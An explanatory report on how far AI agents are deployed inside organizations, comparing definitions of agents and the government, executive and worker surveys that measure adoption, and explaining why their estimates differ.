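# Measuring how far AI agents are actually deployed inside organizations

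## What counts as an AI agent, and when is one deployed?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out several steps of a task, such as running code, querying a database or sending a message, rather than only answering questions. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An agent is deployed when an organization uses it in its real work. A company that has only bought licences for an agent, or is trying it out on last year's customer emails, has not deployed it yet.

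Neither definition is standard, which is partly why estimates of how many organizations use agents range from about 1 percent to more than half. The low figure comes from *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In early 2025, 16 percent of those businesses used AI of any kind, and 7 percent of the AI users used "agentic AI", or roughly 1 percent of all businesses. The high figure comes from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey report of the consultancy McKinsey, in which well over half of respondents from organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue reported at least experimenting with agents. A year of growth and the size of the firms explain some of the gap, but the two surveys also asked about different things.

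### One refund request, three systems

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop asking for a refund because a lamp arrived broken. The order is five weeks old, past the shop's 30-day limit, but the courier mislaid the parcel for two of those weeks.

Rule-based automation, the oldest of the three approaches, requires someone to specify the conditions in advance, such as a valid order number, a purchase within the last 30 days, and a price below a set limit. The software checks each claim against these conditions and pays or refuses. The shop's software would refuse a claim made five weeks after purchase, unless a programmer had written a rule for lost parcels. Robotic process automation (RPA) also follows steps set in advance, using a script that repeats a fixed series of clicks and entries across several office programs.

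A chatbot built on a language model handles the message itself much better. It can explain the policy, suggest that the 30 days might run from delivery, and draft a polite claim. But it changes nothing in the shop's records, and a clerk still has to look up the parcel, make the decision and send the money.

An agent connects the same kind of model to the shop's software and lets it choose each step as it goes, with no order fixed beforehand. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for engineering teams, contains nearly the same case, a sample order-management agent with one tool for tracking an order and another for starting a refund. The model's first output is a tool call, meaning one action that a model takes through software, in this case a query to the tracking system. The system returns the delivery date, and the model uses it to choose the next step. It might request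 a photograph, then call the refund tool, then message the customer. The loop continues until the model replies without a tool call, an error occurs, or the number of turns reaches a limit.

The shop can supervise some of this work. OpenAI advises companies to rate each tool's risk based on factors such as whether the action is reversible and how much money it involves, and to pause for checks when the risk is high. A cautious shop would probably have a clerk confirm each refund.

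OpenAI counts a system as an agent only if its model controls the workflow, which excludes simple chatbots. Many real products are borderline cases. For example, a shop's chatbot might make one tool call to look up the status of an order and then report it to the customer. It cannot make payments and changes no records. Whether the shop counts as having deployed an agent depends on the definition used.

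### Where the sources draw the line

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about what a system must be able to do to count as an agent, and proposes explicit criteria. Each organization that measures agents has picked a definition to suit the data it can get.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on the logs of the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions. This broad definition is easy to apply to logs because every tool call leaves a record. McKinsey needs a definition that managers can apply from memory. Its questionnaire describes agents as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that act in the real world and can autonomously plan and execute several steps in a workflow. It asks separately about chatbots, software coding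 agents and other AI agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of usage records by OpenAI's researchers, classifies use by product. It treats Codex, OpenAI's platform for coding and other delegated work, as agentic and ChatGPT as conversational.

DSIT's glossary describes agentic AI as systems that autonomously perform tasks, make decisions and act on predefined goals, data and learned experience. That wording seems close to McKinsey's, but the glossary's examples, autonomous vehicles and RPA, set it apart from the other definitions. RPA is one of the examples, so a manager who followed the glossary could report a ten-year-old office script as agentic AI.

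To show how the definitions differ, the verdicts below apply each source's stated definition to two borderline systems, the order-lookup chatbot and a fixed refund script.

| Source | Test for an agent | Chatbot that looks up an order | Fixed refund script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues (McKinsey) | Foundation model that plans and executes several steps autonomously | Probably not: one step, little to plan | No: no foundation model |
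| Anthropic | AI system with tools for taking actions | Yes: the lookup is a tool call | No: no AI model makes the calls |
| Johnston and colleagues (OpenAI) | Use of Codex, as against ChatGPT | No: it is not Codex | No |
| DSIT | Autonomous tasks, decisions and actions, with RPA as an example | Unclear | Yes, as RPA |

A line between products is easy to apply consistently, but it misclassifies some turns in both directions, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. In the week before June 11, 2026, 60.3 percent of turns in Codex, the "agentic" product, invoked at least one external tool, as did 21.9 percent of turns in ChatGPT, the "conversational" one. (A turn is one request together with everything the system does in response.) About two in five Codex turns therefore involved no external tool. ChatGPT has far more users than Codex, so it may well account for more tool-using turns in total.

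Drawing the line by tool use instead of by product would not settle what counts as agentic. Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect proxy, because some tool calls occur in ordinary conversation and some agentic work needs few tools. For example, a quick web search to answer a factual question counts as tool use, but few people would call it delegation.

The term "agentic AI" is also defined inconsistently. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes an AI agent, which acts on its environment with some autonomy, from "agentic AI", which generally means several coordinated agents pursuing complex objectives over extended periods with little supervision. The shop's single refund agent is not agentic AI by that definition, though even a script can be by DSIT's. Many respondents probably treat the two terms as synonyms, so it is risky to compare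 answers about one with answers about the other.

### From access to scaling

Even if everyone agreed on what an agent is, they would still have to agree on when an organization has one. Staff usually get access first, through a licence or a free account. A pilot is a limited trial, often with one team. In production, the agent handles live work. Scaling means extending that use across a business function or the whole organization.

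Sources differ on the stage at which an agent counts as deployed. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents, kept the 86 whose systems were in production or in a pilot, and called all 86 "deployed". This is reasonable because many of those systems serve real users every day, and even a pilot with real customers does some real work. McKinsey offers its respondents the stages "experimenting", "piloting" and "at least scaling". An agent that has run live for a year in one part of the business and is not going to spread doesn't clearly fit any of these, so one manager could call it a pilot and another could call it scaling.

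The length of the look-back period also affects the count, particularly for occasional use. The US Census Bureau asks firms about the last two weeks, whereas Johnston and colleagues count anyone active in the past 28 days. An agent used only to help close the monthly accounts would be counted in nearly every 28-day window but in only about half of two-week windows.

The number of deployed agents also depends on how much independence the definition requires. Anthropic treats autonomy as a feature of a particular deployment, which depends on the model's behavior, the product's design and how the user chooses to supervise it. The same refund agent software can run with or without a clerk approving each payment. Among the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues studied, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, so requiring longer unattended runs would exclude about two-thirds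 of them.

### Units, breadth and depth

A measure of deployment can count firms, business functions, workers, tasks, tool calls or tokens. Counting firms gives a different result from counting workers, even within one survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper on AI in general, found workers using AI for their tasks in firms that had not formally adopted it. It also found firms that had adopted AI in some business function but had no workers using it for tasks.

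Counting smaller units also distorts the picture. Anthropic counts single tool calls on its public programming interface because it cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session. The company notes that this over-represents work with many steps. If a refund takes four tool calls and a coding job takes 200, a random sample of calls will contain fifty times as many from the coding job, though each job is one piece of delegated work. Counting output tokens, the units of text that a model generates, similarly over-represents tasks that produce a lot of text.

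Counts of active users can miss agents that run without a person starting them. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), which proposes measuring AI adoption inside companies from system logs, acknowledges that its method assumes a human starts each interaction. A refund agent that starts whenever an email arrives may have no "users" in this sense, however many refunds it handles.

Breadth of deployment is how many organizations or workers use agents at all, and depth is how much work those users hand over. Depth is harder to survey. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has used the number of different AI technologies in each firm as a stand-in for depth, though it acknowledges that not every technology is relevant to every business. In 2026 it added questions on how extensively firms use AI and what share of their staff use it.

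Adoption rates also differ in how they weight firms. A firm-weighted rate is the share of firms that use AI, so small firms dominate it, while an employment-weighted rate counts each firm by its number of employees, which shifts the weight to large firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms and 56.2 percent of employment. If all of them used agents and no smaller firm did, the firm-weighted rate would be 0.9 percent and the employment-weighted rate 56.2 percent. Even the employment-weighted rate would include everyone who works at a firm that uses agents, and most of those people might never have used one themselves.

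The evidence comes in six main kinds. Statistics offices and central banks survey businesses and workers. The best of these surveys use a probability sample, which is drawn at random from a known list so that the results can be projected to the whole population with a stated error. Consultancies and software vendors poll managers and executives. AI companies analyze the usage records (telemetry) that their products log automatically. Researchers search public software repositories for traces of coding agents. Payment firms estimate adoption rates from their customers' spending, as the corporate card company Ramp does in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Job advertisements show which employers want people who can build or run agents.

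### One firm under different rules

A hypothetical firm has 500 employees, all of whom have a chat assistant. A customer service bot answers questions and looks up orders, but passes refunds to staff. The firm's twelve software engineers all use a coding agent and approve each of its actions before it takes effect.

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The firm used AI of any kind in the last two weeks | Full adopter | The chat assistant is enough; this measures AI, not agents |
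| Someone uses an agent in live work | Full adopter | The engineers do |
| Agents are scaling in at least one function | Full adopter | The whole engineering team uses one |
| Share of workers who used an agent in the past 28 days | Partial adopter, at 2.4 percent | 12 of 500 |
| Agents are scaling across the organization | Non-adopter | 488 employees have only a chat assistant |
| An agent must complete several steps without approval | Non-adopter | Engineers approve each action, and the bot only looks things up |

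Slightly different facts would change the verdicts again. If the firm had sixty engineers and only twelve used the agent, the third row would probably become a pilot. If those twelve paid for it on personal plans, Johnston and colleagues' method would count them as individual users rather than organizational ones, and the executive who answers the survey for the firm might not know about them. An employment-weighted survey that accepted the second rule would count the firm as 500 workers at an adopting employer because twelve of them used the agent.

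Measuring depth of use gives yet another result. Suppose each engineer gets 500,000 output tokens a day from the coding agent, and each of the other 488 employees gets 2,000 from the chat assistant. Excluding the bot, the agent produces about 6 million of the firm's 7 million daily tokens, or 86 percent, though only 2.4 percent of staff use it.

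## What do government business surveys measure, and do they ask about agents?

Government surveys are the best evidence on how many firms use AI of any kind, because statisticians sample firms mostly at random and count those that don't use AI as well as those that do. But the surveys contain very little about agents. Most of their questions treat AI as a single category, and the questions that divide it into types usually have no category that fits agents.

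### How the US Census Bureau's survey works

The largest of these surveys is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers nonfarm businesses with employees. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the sample contains about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of roughly 200,000. The Bureau surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business receives the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. The AI question, like most of the others, covers the previous two weeks.

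Because consecutive releases come from different firms, small changes between them mean little. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, tabulates the Bureau's figures. The share of firms using AI fell from 18.9 percent in late January 2026 to 17.5 percent two weeks later, and was back at 18.9 percent by early March, but probably few firms stopped using AI and then resumed. Releases 12 weeks apart normally come from the same panel, so comparing them is safer. The panel that reported 18.9 percent in January reported 19.8 percent in April, 21.5 percent in July and 24.6 percent in early October.

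### Two changes of wording

When the Census Bureau added AI to the survey in autumn 2023, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". On November 17, 2025, it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the old wording was meant to capture AI in production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails. A window maker whose bookkeeper used a chatbot to chase unpaid invoices could truthfully have answered no to the old question but would have to answer yes to the new one.

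The new wording sharply raised the reported rate of AI use. In *AI and Employment*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) reports that the rate under the old wording rose from 3.7 percent of firms at the start of the series to about 10 percent by late 2025. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, puts the first figure under the new wording at 17.3 percent. AI use was growing, but not fast enough to explain an increase of about 70 percent in two months.

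Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would not reliably join the two series, because the right multiplier differs between groups of firms. About 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported AI use in September 2025, and about 30 percent did by February 2026, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the software developer Willison (2026). That is a factor of 2.5, though a few months of real growth account for part of it. EIG found that the gap also varies by industry. A reliable conversion would need the same firms to answer both versions for the same two weeks. Without one, a chart with an unbroken line through November 2025 shows a jump that is mostly not real growth.

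The Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, because an executive order of September 29 had directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI. The questionnaire now uses "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. It also has a new set of examples, including SI-powered forecasting and generative SI for coding.

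The renaming does not seem to have changed the headline figure much so far. In Kent Applied's table, the last rate under the old name was 24.6 percent, and the first two under the new name were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, the second covering the two weeks to November 1, 2026. More firms now answer "do not know". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts the share at 13.9 percent and notes that nobody has established a link to the new name. The answer was already fairly common in at least one sector. Just before the change, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses said they used AI and 63.0 percent said they did not, which leaves about 9 percent.

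About a quarter of US employers use AI in some part of the business. The rate is higher in large firms, but it does not rise steadily with size. Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October 2026 range from 21.1 percent of firms with five to nine employees to 40.7 percent of those with 250 or more. The rate for firms with one to four employees is 23.3 percent, slightly higher than for those with five to nineteen.

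The rate covers AI of every kind, but it still limits how common agents can be, because a firm that correctly reports using no AI has no agents either. In early November, therefore, at most about a quarter of US firms were using agents and knew they were using AI. If every firm that answered "do not know" was using AI, the limit would be about 39 percent. The survey does not measure how far below these limits the true figure lies.

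### The AI supplement

The Bureau has twice added a longer set of AI questions to the survey. The second supplement ran from November 17, 2025, to February 8, 2026. Those 12 weeks cover one full cycle of the panels, so the Bureau contacted each of the 1.2 million businesses in the sample once. About 117,000, or roughly 10 percent, responded.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the working paper based on these answers, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in no more than three of the fifteen business functions on the questionnaire, which range from production to legal work. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent of firms using AI), strategy and business development (45 percent), and IT (41 percent).

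Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms reported using AI in a business function. At least 5 percent of firms therefore had workers using AI without reporting its use in a business function. The real share must be higher, since some firms reported using AI in a business function but not by workers. Part of the difference may come from timing, because the question about workers covers the last six months, while the survey's main AI question covers two weeks.

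The supplement also asked what AI does to employees' tasks, which is about as close as it comes to asking about delegation. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only supplemented or enhanced employees' work. *Microstructure* reports that 71 percent of the firms that had used AI to replace employees' tasks had replaced only a small number of them.

The question distinguishes AI that replaces employees' tasks from AI that assists with them. Agents do both, so the remaining third is not the share of AI users that have agents. A translation program can replace an employee's task without being an agent, and an engineer who hands work to a coding agent and approves each of its actions would probably say that AI enhances the job.

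### "Virtual agents" are mostly chatbots

No question in the supplement covers agents separately. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) questionnaire covers AI in general, generative AI, functions and tasks, employment, and what the firm changed to use AI. One of the tasks it lists for generative AI is "software coding or debugging". A firm would tick that box whether its programmers accept suggested lines of code or hand over whole jobs to an agent.

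A question about agents would fit most naturally in a list of AI technologies, which the first supplement included. For the second, the U.S. Census Bureau (2025) planned to replace that list with two questions, one on AI techniques and one on business functions, to make the concepts clearer. The questionnaire dated July 2025 lists business functions but not AI techniques.

The survey's main question listed "virtual agents" as an example of AI both before and after November 2025. This is an older business term for software that converses with customers, and it was on the form in 2023, when language-model agents were barely in use. The October 2026 wording makes the meaning clearer by giving "virtual SI agents for customer service" as its example. Some of those systems may now issue refunds or change bookings, which would make them agents in the modern sense. But the phrase is only an example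 in a yes-or-no question about all AI, so the question produces no separate figure for virtual agents.

Statistics Canada publishes a figure for "virtual agents or chat bots". Its *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2 percent of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the 12 months before the survey, which ran in April and early May. Of these, 28.2 percent, or about 5 percent of all businesses, had used virtual agents or chatbots. This figure could easily be mistaken for a measure of agents. Reporting the previous year's results, the news site Decoder.ca came close to that mistake when it wrote that a quarter of the businesses using AI had "AI agents or chatbots".

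Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (Bryan, Sood and Johnston, 2025) interprets the 2025 rise in the share of businesses planning to use virtual agents or chatbots as a sign of more customer-facing applications. None of the seventeen types of AI named in the published list is an agent that carries out tasks with tools. Robotic process automation is listed separately, at 5.0 percent of AI users, which at least keeps fixed scripts apart from chatbots.

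The Canadian list also shows that many respondents know little about the technology behind their software. Large language models are neural networks, so every business that uses a large language model also uses a neural network. Yet 24.8 percent of AI users reported large language models and only 2.3 percent reported neural networks. Answers about "AI agents" might be no more reliable if the term were added to the list without an explanation.

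### Two British surveys

The ONS asks about AI in its Business Insights and Conditions Survey, which is voluntary and runs every two weeks. The survey shows firms a list of technologies instead of defining AI as a single concept, and it counts a firm as using AI if it uses at least one of them. AI use among businesses with 10 or more employees rose from about 12 percent in September 2023 to about 35 percent in June 2026.

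Large language models were the most common type of AI, used by 18 percent of businesses, followed by visual content creation at 16 percent. The other published categories are data processing and image processing with machine learning, robotics, and "other". An agent built on a language model would presumably be counted under large language models, along with every chatbot. If managers classified their tools correctly, 18 percent would be a rough upper limit on the share of businesses using such agents, much tighter than the 35 percent for all AI. However, the Canadian answers suggest that many managers would misclassify their tools.

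The ONS first asked businesses how extensively they use AI in June 2026. Only 10 percent of those using it said "extensively", or 3 or 4 percent of all businesses with 10 or more employees. Large firms were much more likely than smaller ones to be unsure. That is a problem for measuring agents, because in a firm with thousands of staff, the person filling in the form may never have heard of an agent that one team runs.

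The DSIT telephone survey, the source of the 1 percent estimate, differs because it gave agentic AI its own category. Interviewers called businesses with at least five employees between February 12 and May 2, 2025, and asked for the person responsible for technology. They read out five technologies and asked whether the organization was currently using each, "including piloting".

The estimate that 1.1 percent of all businesses used agentic AI (7 percent of the 16 percent that used AI) is based on only 59 businesses that reported using it. With 700 AI users in the sample, sampling error alone gives the 7 percent a range of about 5 to 9 percent, or roughly 0.8 to 1.4 percent of all businesses. Excluding pilots, which were 16 percent of the agentic cases, lowers the estimate from 1.1 to about 0.9 percent.

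A bigger worry is that some of the 59 businesses may have counted other kinds of automation as agentic AI. DSIT's glossary included robotic process automation among its examples of the term. About 13 percent of those reporting agentic AI said they had used it for more than two years, which means since before the spring of 2023, when hardly any business could have been running an agent built on a language model. Among firms that used AI or planned to, the sector most likely to report agentic AI was agriculture, mining, manufacturing and energy, at 12 percent, slightly ahead of information and communication. Some of these firms were probably thinking of automated machinery or scripts. In 100 follow-up interviews, few people knew the term "agentic AI", and very few could say how the technology worked.

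Other errors would push the estimate down. DSIT acknowledges that the survey cannot detect "shadow AI", which staff use without the organization's knowledge. A manager who did not recognize the term may also have answered no even though the firm's programmers were using a coding agent. It is hard to say which errors were larger.

The estimate also comes from interviews that ended 19 months before December 2026, and the ONS has recorded rapid growth in AI use of every kind since 2023. The 1 percent is a reasonable estimate of the share of British firms that knowingly used something they called agentic AI in early 2025, but it is too old to quote as a current figure.

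### How much the figures can bear

| Survey | Firms using AI of any kind | Closest item to agents |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau, two weeks to November 1, 2026 | 25.0 percent | "Virtual SI agents for customer service", as an example only |
| Statistics Canada, 12 months to spring 2026 | 19.2 percent | "Virtual agents or chat bots": 28.2 percent of AI users |
| ONS, June 2026, 10 or more employees | 35 percent | Large language models: 18 percent of firms |
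| DSIT, early 2025, 5 or more employees | 16 percent | "Agentic AI": 7 percent of AI users |

These surveys include firms with no interest in AI, which is their great strength. Two in five Canadian businesses told Statistics Canada that AI was not relevant to them, and 80 percent of the firms in the DSIT survey neither used it nor planned to. A poll that recruits managers who follow technology would miss most of these firms. The statistics offices also draw their samples at random. DSIT's method was a little weaker, since its interviewers worked from a commercial database and had targets for each sector and size of firm.

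A random sample protects against bias only if the selected firms answer, and many do not. About 44 percent of the Canadian sample responded, 27 percent of the ONS sample, and 10 percent of the firms approached for the Census supplement. With 117,000 responses, the American estimate that 18 percent of firms use AI has a random sampling error of only about 0.2 percentage points. But if just 12 percent of the firms that did not respond used AI, the true rate would be 12.6 percent, making the estimate more than 5 percentage points too high. The estimate could equally be too low, if firms busy with new technology have less time for forms.

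The U.S. Census Bureau adjusts its weights to compensate for nonresponse, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. Weighting can correct for a shortage of small construction firms among the respondents, for example, but it cannot do much if the ones that use AI are more likely to respond than those that don't. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the level. As long as the same kinds of firms keep answering, the bias should stay about the same, so the rise from 17.3 to 24.6 percent between November 2025 and October 2026, when the question's wording did not change, is good evidence of real growth.

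For measuring agents, how long the process takes matters more than the response rate. The U.S. Census Bureau finished testing its second supplement with respondents in June 2025 and published the results in May 2026. Testing is worthwhile because a question that firms misunderstand produces bad data, however many of them answer it. But a technology can change a great deal in eleven months, and the questionnaire described AI as it was in summer 2025.

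Statistics offices also have good reason not to keep revising their questions, as the November 2025 break shows. They could leave the main series undisturbed by adding a follow-up question about agents for firms that say they use AI. Few of DSIT's interviewees knew the term "agentic AI", so the question should probably describe what the software does. The offices could ask, for instance, whether any AI system sends messages, changes records or makes payments by itself, and whether it does so in live work or only in a trial.

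### What the offices plan

Statistics Canada will begin publishing new business statistics in 2027 under a program called TechStat. They will cover which AI technologies businesses use, how common those technologies are, and their benefits and problems. *Census Bureau seeks public input on expanded business survey*, an article on the website Worktraining, reports that the US Census Bureau has been considering more frequent results from its AI supplement. The article describes new questions about generative AI and AI's effect on staff numbers, including new employees.

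The ONS is the most explicit about agents. It is exploring new measures of how firms build AI into their processes, "including agentic workflows", but gives no date for adding a survey question. It is also considering a thematic account for AI, a set of statistics that would bring together AI's part in the national accounts. It aims to recommend by March 2027 whether the account is feasible and worthwhile, so any detailed figures from it would probably come later.

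## Why do careful surveys of the same economy disagree?

Even for AI in general, well-run surveys of the United States gave very different results at the end of 2025. In the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, 18 percent of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which a group of economists runs online, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of business executives, 78 percent of employment was in firms that used AI. Allen compared these figures in the Federal Reserve note of April 2026.

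### Counting firms and counting jobs

Allen thinks the surveys probably disagree mainly because they count different units and sample different mixes of firms. Large firms are the most likely to use AI, so weighting firms by employment gives a higher adoption rate than counting each firm equally.

The table below combines Allen's figures for the size of US firms with the Census Bureau's rates of AI use from spring 2026, which the loan-comparison website LendingTree tabulated. The rate for the smallest firms is a simple average of four narrower size classes, whose rates range from 19.0 to 21.3 percent.

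| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 19.8% |
| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25.8% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32.0% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37.3% |

Each average is the sum of the four rates, each multiplied by its weight:

- By firms: 0.950 × 19.8 + 0.026 × 25.8 + 0.015 × 32.0 + 0.009 × 37.3 = 20.3 percent
- By employment: 0.266 × 19.8 + 0.076 × 25.8 + 0.097 × 32.0 + 0.562 × 37.3 = 31.3 percent

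The result for firms is slightly above the published 19.8 percent because a simple average gives too much weight to firms with 20 to 49 employees. Both results are close to the 18 and 32 percent in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, so weighting explains about 14 points of the 60-point gap between 18 and 78 percent.

It could not explain the rest even under generous assumptions. If every firm with 250 or more employees used AI, and smaller firms used it at the Census rates, the employment-weighted rate would be about 67 percent. *Microstructure* reports employment-weighted rates of 60 to 70 percent for very large firms in information, professional services and finance, which are among the heaviest users. The Atlanta Fed's average for the whole economy is higher than those rates.

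The Atlanta Fed also publishes an unweighted rate, which counts each firm in its sample once and is still 69.4 percent. Large firms make up a far greater share of the sample than of the economy, but that doesn't explain the result either, because applying the Census rates to the same mix of firm sizes gives only about 28 percent. The Atlanta Fed's executives therefore report AI use about two and a half times as often as the Census Bureau's respondents at firms of similar size.

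### Who answers

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026, using the Atlanta Fed's questions. Central banks run three of the four panels, and a university runs the Australian one. In the US and Britain, recruiters telephone each firm to confirm the executive's identity and position, and respondents are not paid. These safeguards matter because people pretending to be executives can make up as much as 80 percent of respondents in paid online surveys. About 70 percent of the American respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, and 64 percent of the British respondents are finance directors.

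The study reports that 69 percent of firms use AI, with 78 percent in the US, 71 percent in Britain, 65 percent in Germany and 59 percent in Australia. Although the study describes these as shares of firms, the American, British and German figures are weighted by employment. Only the Australian figure counts every firm equally, which may partly explain why it is the lowest.

Senior executives probably know more about their firm's software than whoever fills in the Census form. In the last four Census surveys of 2025, 10 to 11 percent of respondents answered "do not know", according to Allen. If all the firms of those respondents used AI, the Census rate would rise from 18 to about 29 percent. Nobody has measured how many respondents answer "no" because they are unaware of AI that their firm uses.

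The executive panels may also attract unusual firms. Executives who answer a central bank's questions every month may well run better-managed companies than those who ignore them, and Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use was more common in productive, high-paying firms. They checked that sales and employment in the American and British panels follow national totals, which is reassuring, but a panel could follow those totals and still contain too many firms that are keen on technology.

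The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers about themselves instead of asking managers. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) explain that the survey company Qualtrics recruits about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 per wave from a paid online panel. The panel is not a random sample of the population, so the economists set targets for characteristics such as age, education and income, then reweight the answers to match a large government household survey. Their estimates of hours, earnings and working from home, which they did not target, come close to official figures.

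Gallup gets similar results from a panel that it recruits by random sampling. *AI Use at Work Rises*, by Kemp, reports that 45 percent of US employees surveyed in August 2025 said they used AI at work at least a few times a year. The Real-Time Population Survey, which covered only generative AI, found 41 percent three months later. Two samples drawn so differently would be unlikely to agree this well if the paid panel were badly skewed. Gallup's figure had reached 53 percent by August 2026, according to its tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*.

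### One question or a list

The Census Bureau asks firms a single yes-or-no question about AI and gives a few examples. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of technologies, including data processing with machine learning, text generation with large language models, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and asks which they use. A firm that ticks any of them counts as using AI. A warehouse manager who doesn't think of sorting robots as AI would probably answer no to the Census question but tick "robotics" on the Atlanta Fed's list.

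Older technologies add a lot to the 78 percent total. Firms whose executives ticked large language models accounted for only 54 percent of US employment. The other 24 points come from firms that ticked only other technologies on the list.

Europe's main survey of business technology also uses a list, which covers eight AI technologies. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares it with the Census survey. In European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it to produce goods or services. About 7 percent of US firms used AI in production in early 2025, so the European ratio implies that 34 percent used it for some purpose. When the Census Bureau widened its question to cover all business functions, it found only 17 percent. The St. Louis Fed's economists suspect that the European survey's list accounts for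 much of the remaining difference. That is plausible, but their prediction assumes that American firms divide their AI use between production and other work as European firms do.

British evidence suggests that a list can't fully explain the disagreement. The ONS uses a list very similar to the one in the Bank of England's executive panel, yet its rate for June 2026 was 35 percent, compared with 71 percent in the Bank's panel about six months earlier. Weighting by employment would close some of the gap. The rest presumably comes from who answers and which firms take part.

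Survey results also depend on what respondents understand by "use", and two American surveys have measured this by asking the same firms different questions. In a December 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, 70 percent of businesses in its region provided employees with AI tools, but only 56 percent used AI in their operations (Kosakow and Waddell, 2026, *Firms and Artificial Intelligence*). In the Census supplement, the employment-weighted rate was 32 percent for AI use in a business function and 41 percent for workers using AI in their tasks, though the two questions also covered different periods.

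### How much use is enough

Most of these surveys count a firm as an AI user if it uses any AI at all. The Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) shows how much this threshold affects the result. In May 2026, two-thirds of the 313 Texas executives who responded said their firms used AI. Of those firms, about a quarter were only testing it, about half had a small share of employees using it regularly, and about a fifth had many regular users. Excluding firms that were only testing AI lowers the rate from 67 to about 49 percent, and counting only firms with many regular users lowers it to about 14 percent. The sample is small and covers one state, but changing the threshold alone produces nearly as wide a range as Allen's three national figures.

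The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found a similar pattern in its region. The bank's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 61 percent of service firms and 51 percent of manufacturers had used AI in their business processes in the six months to August 2026, up from 40 and 26 percent a year earlier. These figures exclude firms that used AI only to search for information, so the threshold was a little higher than in some other surveys. Even so, among firms using AI, the median share of workers who used it was just 17 percent in services and 7 percent in manufacturing.

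Workers' reports also suggest that much of the use is light. In the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". Four in five detailed occupations have adoption rates above 20 percent, but only one in six has a rate above 70 percent, so many workers don't use AI even though others in the same occupation do.

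Allen suggests that Census respondents may set a higher threshold for what counts as using AI than respondents to other surveys do. Firms that are used to the original, narrower question might still not count an occasional chatbot query. Nobody has tested this. If it is true, the effect should fade, because the Bureau replaces its sample every year.

### Use that managers do not see

Staff may use AI without their employer's permission or knowledge, which would raise adoption figures in surveys of workers but not in surveys of firms. Early workplace surveys found a fair amount of such use. Allen doubts that this still explains much of the disagreement, since executives themselves now report high rates of AI use.

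Estimates of how much AI use is unsanctioned are mostly conjecture. According to a commentary by TinyFish, 6.8 percent of firms in the Census supplement reported that workers used AI for tasks but did not report AI use by the firm. TinyFish rightly warns against treating this as a measure of unauthorized use. The same person usually answered both questions for the firm, so that person knew about the use, and an employer may be happy for staff to use a chatbot.

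Gallup's data have a similar limitation. In August 2026, 53 percent of employees used AI at work, but only 49 percent said their organization had integrated it. At least 4 percent of employees therefore used AI without reporting that their employer had introduced it. In a report quoted by HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, Gallup suggested that an earlier gap of this kind came partly from employees using personal AI tools. But many employees don't know what their employer has introduced, and one in five was unsure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

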